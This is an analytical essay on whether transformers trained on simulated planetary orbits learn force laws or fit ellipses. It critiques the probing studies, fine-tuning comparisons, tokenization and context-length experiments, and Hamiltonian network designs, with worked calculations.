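Evidence for the last possibility is mixed. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that fine-tuning may only put "thin wrappers" around what a network has already learned, in which case it should do little harm. But *The Observer Effect in World Models* repeated the force test on orbits outside the training range and found that forces recovered by a linear probe of the frozen transformer had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for full fine-tuning.

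## Is the physics missing, or does the test remove it?

The gap between those two correlations, 0.91 for the frozen transformer and 0.05 for the fine-tuned one, is the main evidence that the network had learned some physics before anyone tested it for forces. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Christian Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overwrote a sound physical model, much as a measurement can disturb what it measures. Their results suggest that the frozen network contains information about force, but don't show that the network uses it to predict orbits. The comparison with fine-tuning is also less fair than it looks.

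### A fixed linear map on frozen activations

Internò and colleagues call their method PhyIP, short for Non-Invasive Physical Probe. It fits a linear probe to the frozen network's 768 activations at each time step, written h(t):

s(t+1) = W h(t) + b

where s is a physical quantity such as force, and W and b are constants. One W and one b have to serve for every orbit and every moment. A planet's force vector turns as the planet moves, and a probe with a different W for each time step could follow the turning by itself. After fitting the probe, the researchers test it on systems outside the training range and run PySR on its outputs to look for a formula.

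They also derive an upper limit on the probe's error. Over a short step, the change in s is roughly the slope of s times the change in the system's state. A network that predicts the next state well must contain the change in state, so a linear map can multiply that by the slope. But a fixed map has to use an average slope, and it goes wrong to the extent that the slope varies. In symbols:

average of |W h(t) − Δs|² ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + a term of order Δt⁴

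Here Δs is the change in s over one time step Δt, ε is the network's prediction error, Var(x) is the variance of the states, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. K is the curvature, the maximum rate at which the slope of s changes. K is zero for momentum, which is proportional to velocity, and large for gravity, which rises steeply near the star.

For gravity, the limit is too loose to be useful. Per unit of GM, the pull at 0.3 AU is 1/r², or about 11, and its second derivative is 6/r⁴, or about 741. The limit multiplies the square of this second derivative by the variance of the positions, which is hundreds of square AU for the simulated orbits, so it allows errors far larger than the force. The derivation also assumes a network that adds an update to the current state, whereas the orbit transformer picks from a list of bins.

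Where the limit does apply, a good readout is weaker evidence that the network has a physical model. Any network that predicts accurately would give a good readout, whether it computes forces or solves Kepler's equation.

### Forces before and after fine-tuning

The researchers repeated the force test on orbits with several kinds of readout:

| Method | Mean percentage error | Correlation with the true force |
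|---|---|---|
| Linear map on the raw input | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Frozen network, linear probe | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Frozen network, small neural network as probe | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Frozen network, separate linear probe for each time step | 12.1% | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The figure of 0.91 is slightly inflated, because the researchers chose which layer to probe by comparing layers on the test data. It is also unclear how much the test orbits differed from the training orbits. The main text describes 50 out-of-distribution test sets, but the appendix lists "5 Galaxies", Vafa and colleagues' name for random samples from a single test set.

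Correlation is also a weak check on the size of the force, and an inverse-square law is a rule about how that size depends on distance. On the Sun's planets, the frozen probe mostly had a correlation above 0.85, but for Venus it fell to about 0.4. For Uranus the correlation was about 0.8 while the typical error was about 70%, so the probe followed the changes in the force but got its size badly wrong.

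The formulas are a reason for the same doubt. PySR's best formula for the frozen probe is 0.1/r² plus a sine term, and the 0.1/r² term is only 0.001 at 10 AU. A simpler candidate from the same search, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. The result is some way from Newton's law, although it is closer than the formula from the fine-tuned network.

Internò and colleagues compared the network's 12 blocks of layers before and after fine-tuning. Weights in the first five blocks changed by less than 2%, and those in the next six by about 10%. They also compared the activations using centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 if both versions of the network arrange the inputs in the same way and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. The score stayed near 1 in the early blocks and fell below 0.2 in the deep ones. Among the neurons whose weights had changed most, the best correlation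 with the planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while the best correlation with mass held steady.

They infer that fine-tuning erased the quantities that vary along an orbit and left the network relying on constants such as mass. A drop of 0.15 in the best single neuron is too small to show that. A low alignment score shows that the activations have been rearranged, but they may still contain the same information. Fitting a new linear probe to the fine-tuned network would show whether they do.

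The probe and the fine-tuning differed in training data as well as method. The appendix lists 10,000 trajectories for fitting the probe, drawn from the wide range of systems used in pre-training. The fine-tuning set was small, and every star in it had exactly one solar mass. Fine-tuning only the last layer left the earlier blocks unchanged, yet the correlation was only 0.65, so damage to those blocks cannot explain the shortfall. Narrower data, a less suitable layer or a different fitting procedure might explain it.

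### Three simulated gases

Internò and colleagues also applied PhyIP to networks that predict the next frame of a fluid simulation. The target was the total internal energy, meaning the energy of the gas apart from its bulk motion. The table gives the results for a turbulent layer of gas, the outer envelope of a red supergiant star and a supernova.

| Simulation | Error of the network's own predictions | Percentage error, frozen probe | Percentage error, full fine-tuning |
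|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent layer | 0.20 | 36.9% | 41.2% |
| Red supergiant | 0.02 | 18.2% | 21.1% |
| Supernova | 0.30 to 0.40 | 140.4% | 18.3% |

All the networks predicted the supernova poorly, and the frozen probe recovered almost no information about its energy. After fine-tuning, the energy estimates were good, with a correlation of 0.71. The network must have learned most of this from the labels, so a good score after fine-tuning is weak evidence of what a network had learned beforehand. Fine-tuning an untrained network on the same labels would identify such cases.

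In the other two simulations, full fine-tuning did only slightly worse than the frozen probe. So fine-tuning doesn't always destroy what a network has learned about physics, and the collapse on orbits needs a more specific explanation, such as the narrow data.

The energy formulas are less impressive than they first appear. For the turbulent layer, PySR recovered the energy as 1.48 times the pressure, where the true factor is 1.5. But pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the probe only had to find a quantity the researchers had supplied. Their control, a linear map on the raw input, did badly (a correlation of 0.32), probably because it had a separate weight for each of 65,536 input numbers and only nine simulations to learn from. PhyIP used the same weights at every grid point. A control that did the same could have calculated the current energy exactly by multiplying the pressure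 by 1.5 and summing over the grid.

For the red supergiant, the formula was 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where P is pressure, ρ is density and v is the speed of the gas towards or away from the centre. The researchers present the second term as a correction for the energy of moving gas and note that it has the right units. But internal energy excludes this energy by definition, so the term may instead stand in for another quantity that varies with ρv².

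### When the probe does the work

The worry that a probe might learn a task by itself predates the orbit experiments. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, studied probes that identify parts of speech from a language model's activations. They designed *control tasks*, in which every word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. A probe can succeed at these tasks only by memorising the labels. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Popular probes were not selective. On parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective, which supports the choice of a linear probe in PhyIP.

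Selectivity also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests suggested that this probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a control task. Activations usually encode which word is present, and a memorised label depends only on that. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that accounts for how much effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy.

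Force is a continuous quantity, and *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) describes a control for such cases. It shuffles the target values among the inputs, refits the probe and computes

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real targets / error on the shuffled targets)

A linear probe for force would very likely pass this control, because 768 weights cannot memorise thousands of shuffled forces. Passing would show that the information comes from the network, but not whether the network has an inverse-square law, since force could be decodable for a simpler reason.

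### Acceleration from three positions

A program that steps a planet forward can use the rule

x(t+1) = 2x(t) − x(t−1) + a(t)Δt²

where x is position and a is acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the star. Rearranging gives

a(t) ≈ [x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1)] / Δt²

The right-hand side, the *second difference* of the positions divided by the square of the time step, is a linear combination of three positions. A Newtonian network would compute a(t) and use it to get x(t+1). A Keplerian network would get x(t+1) by continuing an ellipse, but if it also encoded the last two positions linearly, a linear probe could recover the acceleration just as well. For the Earth at weekly intervals, the second-difference estimate is within about 0.1% of the true acceleration.

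Internò and colleagues' control does not rule this out. They define the raw input as the current state alone, and a second difference needs three positions. Three of the transformer's actual input positions, taken a week apart, would still be too coarse. Rounding each coordinate to a bin 0.014 AU wide gives a typical error of about 27 AU per year squared in the acceleration, compared with the Earth's actual acceleration of 39.5. Taking positions five weeks apart reduces the error to a few percent, but the result then describes the acceleration five weeks earlier. A network from which force can be read out well must therefore have combined many past positions into an estimate more precise than its bins. Either fitting an ellipse or applying Newton's law would do that. A fair control would give the linear map a long stretch of past positions, and a probe of an untrained transformer would show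 how much of the result depends on training.

The second-difference argument also applies to the force probes that Liu and colleagues use to identify Newtonian networks.

### Finding the computation itself

Barez and colleagues point out that a probe can become evidence about mechanism once researchers change what it reads and watch the effect.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, took this approach to a mass on a spring. They trained 25 small transformers to predict the next position x and velocity v from the preceding ones. For a spring without friction, the exact answer is

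next x = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

next v = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt)

where ω depends on the spring's stiffness and the mass. The four coefficients form a 2 × 2 matrix, called a matrix exponential, that turns the current state directly into the next one. A network could also approximate the answer by combining several past states (a multistep method) or by adding up successive rates of change (a Taylor expansion). Each method has its own *intermediate*, a quantity that it computes on the way, so the researchers looked for the three intermediates inside the networks.

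A simpler problem shows why the intermediate matters. Suppose y = wx, and a network has to predict y₂ from x₁, y₁ and x₂. It can compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply by x₂, or it can compute x₂/x₁ and multiply by y₁. Both methods give the same answer, but the second never computes w.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether they could decode each intermediate, whether networks that encoded it better also predicted better, and how much of the variation in the activations it explained. They also replaced the activations with ones built from the intermediate alone and checked whether the network still worked.

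| Test | Multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² of a linear probe | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that still beat guessing after the replacement | 44% | 44% | 72% |

They also rebuilt the activations for a different time step or a different ω, and the networks then predicted as if those were the true values. This worked best with the matrix exponential.

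All three intermediates were decodable, but the researchers think the networks used only the matrix exponential. To check, they made artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone and probed those. The other two intermediates were about as decodable as they had been in the real networks. An R² of 0.66 can therefore arise for a quantity the network never uses, and force in the orbit transformer could be a similar by-product.

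The evidence is weaker for harder cases than this example suggests. The networks were tiny and the data had no noise. With friction added, the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in the activations, and the researchers report no successful intervention.

Later work has looked at similar systems. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, start from the fact that a spring's next position is a weighted sum of the last two:

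x(t+1) = p x(t) + q x(t−1)

A transformer's attention mechanism, which combines information from past items, also forms weighted sums, but the weights within one attention head are all positive. Multiplying the sum by a negative number can make both p and q negative, but a single head can't give them opposite signs. Duthé and colleagues found that one head reproduced a stiff spring, for which p and q were both negative, but that a softer spring, which needed opposite signs, required two heads.

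Without friction, p is 2cos(ωΔt) and q is −1. Each coordinate of a planet on a circular orbit follows exactly the same rule. A network could therefore predict circular orbits from the last two positions and one number set by the period, without using an inverse-square law, and a second difference of the positions would still give the acceleration.

*Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2025) studies a language model, Qwen3-14B, as it forecasts the motion of three masses joined by springs from numbers in its prompt. Some of the model's activations correlate with the system's total energy, and the correlation strengthens as the prompt gets longer. The researchers used gradients, which measure how much a small change in an activation would alter the output, and found that these activations also matter more for the forecast. Activations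 that correlate with displacement showed no such pattern. This is better evidence than a probe gives that the model uses these activations, but a spring's energy rises with the size of its swing, so the activations may track the size of the swing rather than energy itself.

Christou and colleagues give a clear example of a network that contains information it does not use well. They trained two models on images of a pendulum, and both produced identical internal forecasts. The first model decoded the pendulum's position and velocity from each forecast. The second decoded them once at the start and then advanced them with a learned equation of motion. The second model's error in the angle over 400 steps was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for the first. The starting state in the activations was therefore accurate enough to support a much better prediction than the first model made.

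### Testing whether orbits depend on the encoded force

In the taxi study, editing the encoded position changed the model's next turn as the map required. The same kind of experiment on the orbit transformer needs more care, because the probe's direction for force may partly consist of the predicted next position. Editing it could then shift the output even if the network computes no force. Editing the planet's encoded distance from the star in an early block would be more informative. If the network computes an inverse-square force, doubling that distance should reduce the bend in the predicted path to a quarter. The Earth's path bends by only about 0.0145 AU in a week, roughly one bin, so the effect would have to build up over several steps to be measured reliably.

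The order of the calculation is another clue, because a Newtonian network must compute the force before the next position. If a probe can decode the next position from an earlier block than it can decode the force, the force is probably a by-product.

Half the training sequences have a time step of six months, which is so long that the second difference of three stored positions gives only about 41% of the Earth's true acceleration. A probe that recovered the full value from these sequences, for planets at many distances, would be using more than that difference. It might still be relying on the elliptical shape of the orbit, so this check can rule out only the simplest explanation.

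### The best reply for each side

Internò and colleagues can reply that fine-tuning changes the network, so testing it afterward cannot show what it lacked before. A readout recovers force from the original transformer, although the fine-tuned copy fails the test. In the supernova simulation, fine-tuning produced a good score that did not reflect what the original network had learned. For microscope AI, information that a network encodes but does not use may also be as useful as information it does use.

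Vafa and colleagues' claim is about how the network extrapolates from a few examples. They do not claim that force was undecodable. They also argue that when several descriptions of a system's state are decodable, a standard probe cannot show which one the network uses.

They could also point to the force test by Christou and colleagues, in which the result of fine-tuning depended on pre-training. The average cosine of the angle between predicted and true forces (1 when the directions agree) was 0.34 for an ordinary transformer and 0.54 for one that had learned positions relative to the star and how its own activations should change over time. If fine-tuning erased what a network had learned, pre-training should not make such a difference, though the 0.54 figure comes from a single pre-training run.

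A direct comparison would require fitting the frozen probe to the same labels that Vafa and colleagues used for fine-tuning, at most ten for each of the Sun's eight planets. If the probe still recovered the forces, fine-tuning would be the cause of the poor results. If it failed too, which is quite possible with 768 activations and no more than 80 labelled points, the shortage of labels would explain much of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05.

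## Why do some transformers fit ellipses and others compute forces?

Liu and colleagues accept that the transformer trained by Vafa and colleagues did not learn Newton's law. They attribute this to the division of space into thousands of separate tokens, the build-up of small errors when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, and the long history available for each prediction. After they changed all three and used a simpler set of orbits, a linear probe could read the force almost perfectly from a transformer. When given a long history, the network encoded the shape of the ellipse more accurately than the force. But forces are much easier to learn from a short history on these simpler orbits than on the original ones.

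### A poor map of space

Liu and colleagues tested how well the original network had learned which bins are neighbours. They searched the released version's 768-dimensional embedding space for a direction along which the bins of an axis line up by coordinate. The best fit had an R² of only about 0.86 for both x and y.

The coordinates of 7,000 evenly spaced bins across 100 AU have a standard deviation of about 29 AU, so an R² of 0.86 means a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using the positions they read from the embeddings, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant. They call a map this poor a "deal breaker" because a network needs accurate distances to compute gravity.

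That conclusion is too strong. The same network predicted the next position with a typical error of about 0.007 AU, so its later layers must have recovered positions far more precisely than the linear fit does. Each bin has its own embedding, and later layers can learn where a bin lies even if the embeddings don't form a line. *The Observer Effect in World Models* gives some support for this. In the early layers of such a network, a small neural network recovered the force better than a linear probe did. The linear probe improved with depth and did best at the tenth of 12 blocks. Liu and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the map might be stored nonlinearly.

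To find out what produces a good linear map, they trained small transformers on sine waves, which resemble one coordinate of an orbit. With V bins and D training tokens, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

With 10,000 tokens, this gives an R² of about 0.87 for 1,000 bins and 0.99 for 128 bins. Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same quality. Longer embeddings helped only up to about eight numbers per token.

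However, the formula cannot explain the 0.86. For 7,000 bins and the original 20 billion tokens, it predicts a 1 − R² of about 0.0000001, but the actual value is 0.14. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens, and progress slowed markedly when they tried 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, since each bin appeared about a million times on average in the original training set. More plausibly, training rewards only predicting the correct next bin, so once the later layers can find it, training does little to line up the embeddings any further.

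Christou and colleagues improved the forecasts while keeping the tokens, with 7,000 bins per axis and the full history, by having networks predict changes in a planet's position relative to its star instead of absolute positions. Over 128 generated time steps, the mean squared error fell from 1.08 to 0.20 AU², averaged over three training runs for each method. The runs with absolute positions varied so much that the size of the improvement is uncertain.

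Their force test also partly fits the first diagnosis. They scored the force's direction separately from the error in the whole force vector. The force always points at the star, so a network needs only a good map to get the direction right, not the inverse-square law. The ordinary token network's low direction score of 0.34 may therefore partly reflect a poor map, though the small number of labels may also have contributed.

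### Noise that makes forecasts more stable

Continuous coordinates give a network the spatial map, so it doesn't have to learn one. Vafa and colleagues had tried them and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a network that feeds its own predictions back in accumulates errors, and with continuous outputs nothing limits them. Their first continuous networks often predicted that the planet would fall into the star or fly off to infinity. Tokens partly correct such errors because they restrict each prediction to a fixed set of positions.

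To fix this, they add random noise to the past positions during training but keep the true next position as the target. The network then learns to predict well from a slightly wrong history, which it must do when it continues an orbit from its own output.

The tests used simulated orbits of 100 positions each, with the star fixed at the origin and GM fixed at 1. The semi-major axis ranged from 0.5 to 2 and the eccentricity from 0 to 0.8. The time step was 0.2, which gives about 31 steps per orbit when the semi-major axis is 1. Each network received 50 positions and generated the next 50. An intermediate noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.1, worked best.

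With the best noise level for continuous networks and the best number of bins for token networks, the continuous networks had smaller errors at every training set size. Without noise, they could have larger errors than the best token networks when the training set was large. This probably explains the earlier preference for tokens.

Ziming Liu, the paper's first author, tested token networks on circular motion in *Physics 2 -- Transformers fail to maintain physical consistency for circular motion*. He trained transformers on points moving around circles at a constant rate, gave them 10 points, and had them generate 90 more. The larger networks followed the motion correctly for a few steps. After that, their points stayed close to the circle but jumped around it instead of advancing at a constant rate. The training sequences were only 50 points long, though, so the second half of each 100-point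 path went beyond the length seen in training, which may account for some of the jumps.

### Two past positions or a hundred

With continuous coordinates and noise, the transformers forecast orbits well. Liu and colleagues then varied the context length and probed each network for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse. These parameters were the semi-major axis, the semi-minor axis (half the shortest diameter) and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the star towards the orbit's closest point and whose length here equals the eccentricity. The table gives the best R² from any layer:

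| Context length | Force | Ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these extremes, the ellipse parameters became easier to read and the force became harder to read as the context grew. (One caption in the paper's appendix has this reversed, apparently by mistake.) Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian model and a long one produces a Keplerian model.

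The switch is a matter of degree, because each network encodes both descriptions but one much more precisely than the other. An R² of 0.999 means a typical error of about 3% of the quantity's spread, compared with about 32% for an R² of 0.9. Both networks also receive enough information to compute either description. With GM fixed, two positions determine the ellipse, and the current position alone determines the force.

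That last fact makes the force result less impressive. A network layer computes hundreds of nonlinear functions of its inputs, and a linear probe might combine them into a good approximation of the force even if the network never uses it. Probing an untrained network with the same two inputs would show how much of the 0.999 comes from training. The probe probably relies on more than the second difference of the positions, because at the closest point of the tightest and most elongated orbits in this dataset, the second difference gives an acceleration of about 19 where the true value is 100.

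In the abstract of the conference version of their paper, presented at ICML 2026, Liu and colleagues write of such design choices that "without them, it is impossible to learn". Internò and colleagues reply that the original kind of network encodes physics approximately without any of the three changes. Their probe of a frozen token network with a long context had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83. This is close to the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found with a context of 100. Both groups therefore found that long-context networks partially encode force, and they disagree mainly about how much that matters.

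In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Ziming Liu goes further and says that Vafa and colleagues' transformer was learning a Keplerian model. The evidence for this is indirect, because the ellipse probes were run on new networks with continuous coordinates, and the paper analyzes only the original network's embeddings. Probing that network's later layers for ellipse parameters would test the claim directly. Neither Internò and colleagues nor Christou and colleagues varied the context length, so their work doesn't replicate the switch.

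### How many past positions determine the next?

Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because Newton's second law gives a planet's acceleration, so its future depends on its current position and velocity. In a plane, position and velocity together are four numbers, and two positions also provide four. If the star's mass and the time step are fixed, and the planet does not complete a whole orbit between observations, two positions determine the next one.

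If the star's mass varies, there is a fifth unknown. Suppose planets in two solar systems have the same two successive weekly positions, both about 1 AU from the star. Gravity changes the planet's next step by about 0.0145 AU if the star has one solar mass, and by twice as much if it has two. Two positions are not enough to determine the mass, so a network with a context of two can at best predict an average.

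A third, earlier position solves this because it shows how much gravity changed the previous step. Call the change in the step the *bend*. When the steps are short, its size is GMΔt²/r², where Δt is the time step, so

new bend = previous bend × (previous distance / current distance)²

The new bend points at the star. Adding it to the straight-line continuation, 2x(t) − x(t−1), gives the next position. This calculation doesn't need separate values for GM and Δt, because the previous bend already contains their combined effect. That would be useful in the data of Vafa and colleagues, where only a token at the start of the sequence gives the time step and a short context would soon exclude that token.

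However, three positions are also enough to fit an ellipse. Every point on an ellipse with the star at one focus satisfies

r = p − ux − wy

where p, u and w are constants for the orbit. Three positions give three linear equations for the three constants, and the time between the positions then gives the period. A context of three would therefore allow either method. Liu and colleagues kept GM at 1 throughout, so their experiments don't show which method a network would learn when the mass varies.

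Applying a short context to the original data would also require care, because those sequences interleave the positions of the star and up to ten planets. With ten planets, three successive positions of the same planet span 23 entries, and a context of two entries would contain positions of two different bodies.

Even the straight-line part of the calculation is awkward for a single attention head, because the coefficients, 2 and −1, have opposite signs. In *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion*, Liu trained a single one-dimensional attention head on this rule. The head reached a mean squared error of about 0.001 by making its attention weights depend on the positions. To a first approximation, its coefficients were in the ratio 1.94 to −1. Liu suspects that larger transformers also only approximate the rule, but the post doesn't test them.

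### One week of gravity compared with one bin

In the original data, rounding hides most of the information about force that a short context would need. This can be calculated from the published settings. Each of the 7,000 bins is 100/7,000, or about 0.0143 AU, wide. At 1 AU from a star like the Sun, the acceleration is 39.5 AU per year squared and a week is 0.0192 years, so the bend over one weekly step is 39.5 × 0.0192², or about 0.0145 AU. That is almost exactly one bin. The bend shrinks with the square of the distance:

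| Distance from a Sun-like star | Bend per weekly step | Bend in bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 AU | 0.16 AU | 11 |
| 1 AU | 0.0145 AU | 1 |
| 5 AU | 0.00058 AU | 0.04 |
| 30 AU | 0.000016 AU | 0.001 |

Rounding three positions to their bins produces a typical error of 0.7 bins in each coordinate of the bend. At 1 AU, this error is nearly as large as the bend itself, and at 30 AU it is more than 600 times as large. Most training planets are far from their stars, because their semi-major axes are spread evenly from 0.3 to 42 AU. If we treat the orbits as circular and account for the range of stellar masses, only about 3% of the planets have a weekly bend of at least one bin.

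To learn the force on most planets in the weekly sequences, then, a network has to combine widely separated positions rather than a few neighbouring ones. The bend in a planet's path grows with the square of the time step, and it reaches one bin when the number of weeks between positions roughly equals the planet's distance in AU, or about 30 weeks at 30 AU. The full sequence contains this information because, with five planets, 1,000 entries cover about 166 weeks, during which a planet at 30 AU departs from a straight line by about 16 bins.

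The other half of the sequences are more favourable because their time step is six months. This makes the bend nearly 700 times as large, or about 7 bins at 10 AU and 0.8 bins at 30 AU. But close to the star, six months is too long for a local calculation, because a planet at 1 AU covers half its orbit in one step.

The diagnoses about tokens and context length are therefore connected. Cutting the context to three positions while keeping the original bins would remove most of the evidence of gravity from the weekly sequences, so a network would probably forecast badly and still not become Newtonian. But in the new dataset, the bend at a distance of 1 is 0.04, and rounding doesn't hide it. The switch to a Newtonian model has so far been shown only where each local step contains a clear sign of the force.

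### Is a Keplerian model a failure?

The networks with longer contexts made better forecasts. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse to many positions is less sensitive to noise than computing a force from two. In their earlier experiment, the noise level that worked best was 0.1 per coordinate. At that level, extending a straight line through two positions gives a typical error of about 0.22 in each coordinate, much larger than the 0.04 by which the path bends at a distance of 1. Fitting a curve through 100 positions averages out much of the noise.

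This is a problem for microscope AI, because a developer who chose among these networks by forecast error would pick one with a long context, and the force is harder to read from that network. To choose a short context instead, the developer would need a reason other than forecast error to expect a local law.

Whether the Keplerian network has failed depends on what it was meant to do. In the paper, Liu and colleagues argue that scientific understanding requires knowing the governing mechanism, and they speculate that only a mechanistic model can predict situations radically different from its training data. But in his blog post, Liu calls the Keplerian model a valid world model and compares it to people who can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations.

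Two philosophical accounts also give the Keplerian model some credit. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* treats understanding as a matter of degree. Understanding requires an internal model that captures real patterns, meaning those that compress the data and support predictions much better than chance. An ellipse is such a pattern. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes the progress from Brahe to Kepler to Newton as increasing compression. Kepler replaced a thick book of coordinates with a few numbers per planet, and Newton's laws also covered moons and comets.

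By this standard, computing forces has no advantage over fitting ellipses on the orbit data. An orbit in a plane takes five numbers to describe: its size, eccentricity, orientation and period, and the planet's starting point. Ten planets therefore take 50. Kepler's third law gives all ten periods from the orbits' sizes and one shared constant, which reduces the total to 41. Newton's law also needs 41, with four for each planet's initial position and velocity and one for GM. Computing forces would have an advantage if the planets pulled on one another, because their paths would no longer be exact ellipses, but the simulator leaves those pulls out.

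It therefore seems unfair to call a Keplerian network a failed attempt at Newton's law when that law would not have helped it predict its training data. The network would be a failure if someone relied on it to compute forces, or took its accurate forecasts as proof that it had learned to compute them. If nobody had known the laws of planetary motion, finding Kepler's laws in a network would have been a major discovery.

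To produce Newtonian models, Liu suggests training on more varied systems, some of them chaotic, where continuing a simple curve no longer works. He also suggests encouraging some attention heads to use only recent positions while others keep the whole history. He advises against a strict limit on context length, because tasks such as generating video also need consistency over long periods.

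## How much physics has to be built into the network?

Limiting a transformer to two past positions builds in one fact about mechanics, that the distant past doesn't matter. The graph networks that yielded force laws had much more physics built in. Building in more of the law makes the rest easier to extract, but a network with a false assumption built in can still produce a neat formula. Controlled studies suggest that the most elaborate assumptions often improve forecast accuracy less than simpler ones do.

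The designs can be put in rough order by how much of the answer they supply:

| Design | What the researcher assumes | What remains to be found |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer on tokens | The next item depends on earlier ones | Which bins are neighbours, which past positions matter, and the law |
| Continuous coordinates | Similar numbers mean nearby places | Which past positions matter, and the law |
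| Short memory | The last few positions determine the next | How the force depends on position |
| Pairwise summed messages | One rule covers all pairs, and its effects add up | The rule, and how the sum changes the motion |
| Conserved energy | A single energy function generates all the motion | That function |
| Known kinetic terms | The part of the energy due to motion is known | The potential energy, and friction if the design allows it |

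The order is only rough, because an energy function does not have to be a sum over pairs. The Solar System study is also hard to place in it, since it assumed Newton's second and third laws but no energy function.

### One function that generates the motion

Hamiltonian mechanics, a nineteenth-century reformulation of Newton's, describes a system by its positions q and momenta p (mass times velocity, in simple cases). A single function H(q, p), usually the total energy, determines how both change:

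dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Here ∂H/∂p is the rate at which H changes when only p changes. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, H = p²/(2m) + kq²/2. The equations then give dq/dt = p/m, which is the velocity, and dp/dt = −kq, which is the spring's pull. H stays constant along the motion because its rate of change is

(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

According to *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2022), attempts to learn such functions from data go back to the 1990s. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) introduced the modern version. Its network takes q and p and outputs one number, whose derivatives give the predicted rates of change. Training penalises the difference between these and the true rates. The network therefore conserves its own version of the energy, apart from small errors in the numerical integration.

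On simulated pairs of bodies attracting each other, the Hamiltonian network's test loss was about a tenth of an ordinary network's, and its error in total energy was about 1,600 times smaller. On an ideal spring, the two networks had almost the same test loss, but the Hamiltonian network's energy error was about 450 times smaller.

Lagrangian mechanics uses positions and velocities v instead, and its central function is L = T − V, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The motion follows from

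d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q

For the spring, L = mv²/2 − kq²/2, and the equation becomes m dv/dt = −kq. A Lagrangian network doesn't need momenta, which can't be calculated from positions alone when masses are unknown. But it has to compute second derivatives and invert a matrix to find the acceleration. *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the Hamiltonian form and replaces momentum with a velocity estimated from successive positions.

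### Reading out a potential

A single energy for a whole system is hard to turn into a formula, for the same reason that a direct formula search fails with many bodies. In their 2020 particle study, Cranmer and colleagues therefore built a "flattened" Hamiltonian graph network, in which the total energy is a plain sum:

H = the sum of H_self over all particles + the sum of H_pair over all pairs

One small network computes H_self from a single particle's features, and another computes H_pair from the features of two. H_pair is one number, so the researchers didn't have to find the right message width. For charged particles, symbolic regression on H_pair gave

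0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂

The simulator's potential is q₁q₂/r. The three extra terms contain neither position nor momentum, so they disappear when the program differentiates H, and training can't remove them. Likewise, adding 5m₁m₂ to the gravitational potential −Gm₁m₂/r leaves every orbit unchanged. A reader has to discard such terms, which might otherwise look like an interaction that persists at any distance. The researchers also can't use the check they had used on messages, a linear fit to the true quantity, because the extra terms can be any function of mass and charge.

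The strength of the recovered potential is harder to explain. Its coefficient is 0.0019, while the simulator's is 1. If the network has to reproduce the accelerations, Hamilton's equations fix the coefficient as well as the shape. Rescaled data could account for the difference, but the paper doesn't mention any rescaling.

*Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2023) uses one network for kinetic energy and another for potential energy, so that researchers can interpret each separately.

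### Is conservation what helps?

*Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether energy conservation explains the success of Hamiltonian networks. It compared them on simulated pendulums with neural ODEs, which output the state's rate of change directly and rely on a numerical solver to add up the changes. At the same forecast error, the two kinds of network violated conservation of the true energy by about the same amount.

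The reason is that a Hamiltonian network conserves the function it has learned, and training checks only the slopes of that function. Small errors in slope can add up to a large difference in value, so the learned energy can stay constant while the true energy drifts. For any network whose error in the rates of change stays below δ, Gruver and colleagues show that

energy error after time T ≤ T × δ × (the steepest slope of the true energy)

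This limit is the same with or without a built-in energy function.

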